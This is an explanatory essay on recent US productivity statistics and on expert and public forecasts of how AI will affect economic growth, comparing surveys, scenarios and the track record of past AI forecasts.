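On 8 December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in US businesses outside farming had grown at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. Its first estimate had been 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, revised from a first estimate of 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

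That quarter accounts for half of the year's growth. Productivity grew about 1.2% in those three months, an annual rate of 4.9%. In the previous three quarters, it grew at an annual rate of only about 1.6%.

| Growth in output per hour (% a year) | Latest year | Since late 2019 | 2007–2019 | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nonfarm business | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 (since 1947) |
| Manufacturing | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.0 (since 1987) |

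Whether productivity is booming depends on the comparison. Output per hour is now about 5.4% higher than if it had grown since 2019 at its 2007–2019 rate, but only 0.7% higher than if it had grown at its average rate since 1947. The past seven years could be the start of a period of faster growth, or growth could have been unusually slow in the twelve years before.

Manufacturing has hardly contributed to productivity growth. The December revision lowered its third-quarter growth from +0.3% to −0.5%. This fits with manufacturers using AI less than banks or software companies do, but their productivity had stopped growing long before generative AI existed.

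Productivity at nonfinancial corporations appears to have grown by 5.0% over the year, compared with 2.4% for the nonfarm business sector as a whole. If these corporations produce two-thirds of the sector's output, productivity in the remaining third must have fallen by almost 3%. That seems unlikely, so part of the difference probably comes from how statisticians measure the two groups.

Pay has grown more slowly than productivity. Hourly compensation rose 4.2% over the year, or 0.7% after consumer price inflation. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) also covers this gap. Labour costs per unit of output rose 1.8%. The labour share falls when businesses' prices rise faster than these costs, and in the third quarter it reached a record low of 52.7%. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from a conventional figure of 60%, so it is easier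 to compare their scenarios with changes in the labour share from today than with its level. Over the same year, profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7%. AI could produce this pattern by moving income from workers to owners of capital, but so could strong demand that lets companies raise prices faster than wages.

Total factor productivity would help to separate the effect of better ways of working from that of extra equipment. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* only once a year, and the latest results, for 2025, predate the jump in the third quarter.

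### Has the upswing begun?

In early 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson claimed that the upswing of the productivity J-curve had begun in the US. Figures since then give his claim some support. Output has grown quickly while hours worked have hardly risen, and workers report that AI saves them more time each year.

But AI can account for only part of the higher growth since 2019. Even if employers had used all the time workers say AI saves them to produce more, that would explain about 2.2 of the 5.4 points by which output per hour exceeds its earlier path. The survey may miss some of AI's effect, such as software that serves customers without an employee, but it is unlikely that every saved hour went into useful work. Carollo and colleagues also attributed most of the pickup to factors that predate generative AI.

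The J-curve itself is a reason to doubt that the upswing has begun, because the upswing comes only once firms stop increasing their uncounted investment in reorganising. Adoption is still rising, and most firms that use AI use it in only a few functions, so much of that investment is probably still to come. The upswing could have begun only if the gains at firms that started early outweigh the costs at those now starting.

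Several other explanations could account for some of the growth.

Output growth of 4.9% with unchanged hours is as consistent with a cyclical recovery as with AI. When demand rises, companies first get more out of the staff they already have. A hotel that fills more rooms with the same receptionists and cooks raises its output per hour, but only until it is full. Productivity last grew faster in 2020, when businesses were reopening after the first pandemic closures and ChatGPT did not exist.

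**Data-centre investment.** Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested $412 billion in 2025, about 1.31% of US GDP, according to TechInformed. GDP includes data-centre construction as it happens, whether or not anyone finds a profitable use for the data centre. Imported chips do not add to GDP, because statisticians subtract imports. This spending raises productivity at once only if the people who build data centres and their equipment produce more per hour than the average worker.

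Once a data centre is running, it raises output per hour by giving workers more capital. If a dollar of capital earns 11.5 cents a year, the average in Korinek and colleagues' model, a year's investment of 1.31% of GDP adds 0.15% to output. Chips wear out quickly, so they have to earn more. At 27 cents on the dollar, the same investment adds 0.35%. Both figures overstate the net effect because some of the spending replaces old equipment or has nothing to do with AI.

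**Changes in the workforce.** Average productivity can rise because the mix of workers changes. The shortfall of young people in occupations exposed to AI is less than 1.2% of all jobs. If those people would have produced 60% as much per hour as the average worker, their absence would raise average output per hour by up to 0.5%, even though nobody produces more. Even if AI caused the shortfall, this increase would happen only once, and total output would be lower.

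The December revision raised growth over the year by 0.3 points, mainly because new data showed higher output. This change is large compared with the 0.8-point difference in growth between the period since 2019 and the one before it. Later revisions could raise or lower the figure.

All of these could be true at once, and AI could also be having some effect. An upswing caused by AI should be strongest in the industries that use it most and, within those industries, at the firms that reorganised early. There is no particular reason to expect a recovery in demand to follow that pattern.

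### How long until a new trend is visible

Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that a few good years prove little. A rough formula for how long it takes to detect a lasting increase is

years = (2.8 × s / g)²

where g is the increase in annual growth and s the standard deviation of growth from one year to the next, both in percentage points. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of finding the increase at the usual 95% level of confidence.

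| Increase in growth (points a year) | Years needed if s is 1 | Years needed if s is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 49 | 110 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 28 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2 |

Productivity growth has been 0.8 points higher since 2019, a period of less than seven years. If s, the standard deviation of annual growth, is 1.5 points, the average over that period has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. The computer boom raised growth by about 0.9 points for about nine years. By this test, it may well have ended before anyone could have been confident that it was happening.

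The formula assumes that we know the old trend and the date when growth changed. In practice we know neither, so the wait is longer. The wait is shorter if bad years tend to follow good ones, because the ups and downs cancel out faster. Economists can look at individual industries, or at adoption and investment, instead of waiting for a change to show up in the total.

Official statistics are much more useful for detecting large changes than small ones. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, AI adds about 0.4 percentage points to growth by 2030, an increase that would not be apparent in the national figures for decades. In their extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, which would be obvious within a year. Today's statistics are therefore good evidence that explosive growth has not started, but they tell us little about smaller effects.

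### Similar adoption in other countries

If AI were the main cause of faster US growth, firms in other countries that use it as much should be seeing gains too. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Even executives who used AI regularly may have spent little time on it, since average use among executives was only 1.5 hours a week.

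Insee's figures on computer programming may show an effect in that industry, but even a real effect in one industry can be too small to see in the national total.

The executives expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. If s is 1.5, it would take about 80 years to detect an increase of that size in one country's productivity figures.

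## What economists and AI experts forecast

Those executives looked only three years ahead, and only at their own firms. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for the whole US economy up to 2050 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average.

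### Large advances in AI, ordinary growth

Respondents first estimated how likely each of three levels of AI capability was by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all of the five-day jobs, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. With rapid progress, AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but it counts even if nobody uses it yet.

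The growth figures below are medians, in per cent a year. The last column shows the range from the median respondent's 10th percentile to the median respondent's 90th.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress (%) | Growth 2025–2029 | Growth 2045–2049 | Growth 2045–2049 if progress is rapid | 80% range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0–7.0 |
| AI experts | 62 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.3–9.3 |
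| Superforecasters | 55 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0–7.0 |
| Public | 59 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.5–7.1 |

The economists expect large advances in AI but almost no change in US growth, which averaged 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025. Their growth forecast is still higher than most others. Eight of nine government and private forecasts for 2025–2029 are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the two forecasts for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%.

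Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average. They forecast annual growth of 3.3% for 2025–2029 if it happens, but that figure is hard to interpret because the period ends before AI has to reach the level described. Their forecast for the late 2040s is a better test, because by then AI would have been better than people at most tasks for about fifteen years. They still expect growth of only 3.5% a year. Growth at that rate would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5% would, but no group's median forecast is close to explosive growth of 30% a year.

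### The economists' reasons

The most common reason was slow and uneven diffusion. Economists pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Many also mentioned energy and chip shortages and the time it takes to build data centres. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the study, some doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10% because none ever has.

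Others expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to cancel out part of AI's contribution. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects output per hour to grow 4% a year in the late 2040s. But the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one would fall from about 59% in 2030 to 55% in 2050, which would take roughly 0.4 percentage points a year off GDP growth. The share is 62% today, and Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the total decline, or some 10 million jobs, to AI.

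Respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to bring scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles. Some of them doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure if that happened.

### Where AI experts differ

AI experts are only slightly more confident than economists that AI will advance quickly, but the two groups differ more about what would follow. If progress is rapid, about a quarter of AI experts expect growth of at least 10% a year in the late 2040s, whereas three-quarters of economists expect 4.5% or less. AI experts also expect workers to receive 40% of income, while economists expect 45%, and they forecast a lower median household income than economists do, despite expecting faster growth. Only 47 AI experts answered the growth question, so their true median forecast could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5% to 7%.

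Economists and AI experts give the same median forecast for total factor productivity (TFP) growth with rapid AI progress, 2.5% a year, so the difference between their GDP forecasts must come from capital or labour. If hours worked follow the forecasts of how many people work, the AI experts' figures imply that capital grows about 5% a year, and the economists' figures imply about 2%.

In the economists' forecasts, capital grows more slowly than output, which is odd because AI should make investment in machines more attractive. If capital kept pace with output, their forecasts for TFP and the labour share would imply GDP growth of about 5%. The economists may expect shortages of power and chips to hold back investment. But these figures are medians of separate answers, and respondents may not have checked whether their answers were consistent.

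### Disagreement about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's effect on growth mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variation in economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 into its sources. They conclude that the economists mainly disagree about economics rather than about AI progress. Disagreement about growth at a given level of AI progress accounted for 16% of the variation, and disagreement about AI progress for 0.3%. The remaining 84% or so was uncertainty within each economist's own forecast.

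The last figure is so small partly because most economists expect AI progress to make little difference to growth. The middle half of them put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%. That difference in probability changes expected growth by only 0.13 percentage points if rapid progress adds one point to growth, but by 3.3 points if it adds 25. So disagreement about capabilities matters a great deal to anyone who thinks explosive growth is possible.

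Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may be disagreement about AI, because two people who both assume "rapid" progress could still imagine robots with different abilities. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions tended to do so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics.

Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The survey also displayed past growth figures prominently, which may have pulled respondents' forecasts towards those figures.

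### What the public's answers imply

A survey of 10,980 US adults, published by Korinek and colleagues in September 2026, suggests that people's forecasts depend on how they are asked. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do eight cognitive tasks of increasing difficulty, how widely people would use it, how much it would raise productivity, whether it would replace workers or help them, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. When Korinek and colleagues put the median answers into their own model, the result was close to their "substantial" scenario, with GDP about 8% higher by 2030 than without AI and employment in cognitive occupations 4% lower.

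Spread over five years, 8% is about 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year. Yet when Karger and colleagues asked members of the public about GDP directly, the median forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.4% a year, the same as recent growth. People may not realize how much growth their views on AI imply, or they may expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

Combining the median answers to separate questions can also produce a result that few respondents believe. Suppose one person expects people to use AI for 40% of tasks and gain 10% on each, a second expects them to use it for 10% of tasks and gain 40% on each, and a third expects 40% for both. The first two expect a total gain of 4%, but the median answer to each question is 40%, which implies a total gain of 16%.

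### The record of recent forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous two years, including his own, with what happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

| Subject | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
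| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
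| AI solves an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI researchers and other experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd thinks his own early forecasts were too low mainly because he was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last.

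These misses are related, because faster AI progress than expected would probably push test scores, time horizons and revenue above their forecasts together. The table is therefore closer to showing one large error than six separate ones. Forecasters have sometimes been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same survey's forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was about 20 points too low.

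Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in 2022, experts in an earlier tournament expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025, so the forecast underestimated AI progress, as did most of Todd's examples.

Forecasters also tend to be overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half could be right. If economists are similarly overconfident, their range of 1% to 7% for growth with rapid progress is too narrow.

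### From errors about AI to errors about GDP

Todd also agreed with most forecasters that AI would not yet have had a large effect on GDP or employment. They were right about this, even though the forecasts of capability were wrong.

AI companies' revenue is still small compared with the economy. The $100 billion in the table is about 0.3% of US GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad. Revenue could have been twice the forecast and still added only a fraction of a per cent to GDP, unless customers gained far more from AI than they paid for it. But if revenue doubled every year from $100 billion in 2026, it would reach $800 billion in 2029, or 2.5% of today's GDP. If it tripled every year, it would reach $2.7 trillion, or almost 9%. Within a few years, forecasters who are wrong about revenue growth could therefore be wrong about GDP too.

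Forecasts of AI capabilities can also be wrong by only a short time. Most forecasters were about eight months too late on METR's time horizon, which would hardly affect a growth forecast for 2050. The maths forecast was 28 years too late, which would matter much more if AI is as far ahead of forecasts in other kinds of research.

But correcting economists' views on AI progress would not by itself lead them to forecast very fast growth. Their median growth forecasts for the late 2040s are 2.0% with slow progress, 2.8% with moderate progress and 3.5% with rapid progress. Weighted by the probability they gave each scenario, these average 2.6%. If they became certain of rapid progress and changed nothing else, their forecast would rise by only 0.9 percentage points.

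In February 2026, the institute put some of the same questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers a survey every month, and got similar results. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% for the median economist in the main study, but forecast the same 2.5% growth for 2025–2029. For the late 2040s, the panel's economists expected 3.0% growth, compared with 2.5% in the main study. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the panel's experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to May.

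Economists may have underestimated how quickly people will adopt AI, which is one link between its capability and economic output. Their median forecast was that people would use generative AI in 10.1% of work hours in 2030. The share was about 3.4% in 2024 and 6.3% in spring 2026. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will pass 10% in 2028. The panel's experts expected 18% by 2030.

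No one can yet check the accuracy of the long-range growth forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that even for AI capability, too few forecasts have known outcomes to show whose probabilities are reliable. They also report that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions from the same data.

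### What people who agree about capabilities still dispute

In a large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap could reflect an expectation that companies will be slow to adopt AI, as *AI as Normal Technology* would predict. It could also reflect the wording of the questions, since rephrasing the same question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

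But slow diffusion doesn't seem to explain why economists and AI experts differ. If AI progresses rapidly, economists expect people to use generative AI in 62% of work hours in 2050, and AI experts expect 60%. Superforecasters expect only 33%, yet they forecast slightly faster growth than economists do. One reason may be that the question leaves out work AI does without a person involved, which could matter more for growth.

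People who agree about how widely AI will be used can still disagree about bottlenecks. Growth could be modest even with AI in use for 60% of working hours, if the other 40% includes essential work that AI can't speed up or if companies can't get enough electricity to run more AI. The forecasts of capital growth suggest that economists and AI experts differ substantially about these bottlenecks.

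Finally, AI might shorten the delay before its benefits arrive. Economists who cite electrification assume that companies will again need decades to reorganise. AI agents can do some of that work, but they can't shorten regulatory trials. If AI reaches the rapid level in 2030 and takes another 25 years to affect productivity, the effect comes in 2055, after the last period the survey covers. If AI cuts the delay to 10 years, the effect comes in 2040, early enough to show up fully in growth in the late 2040s.
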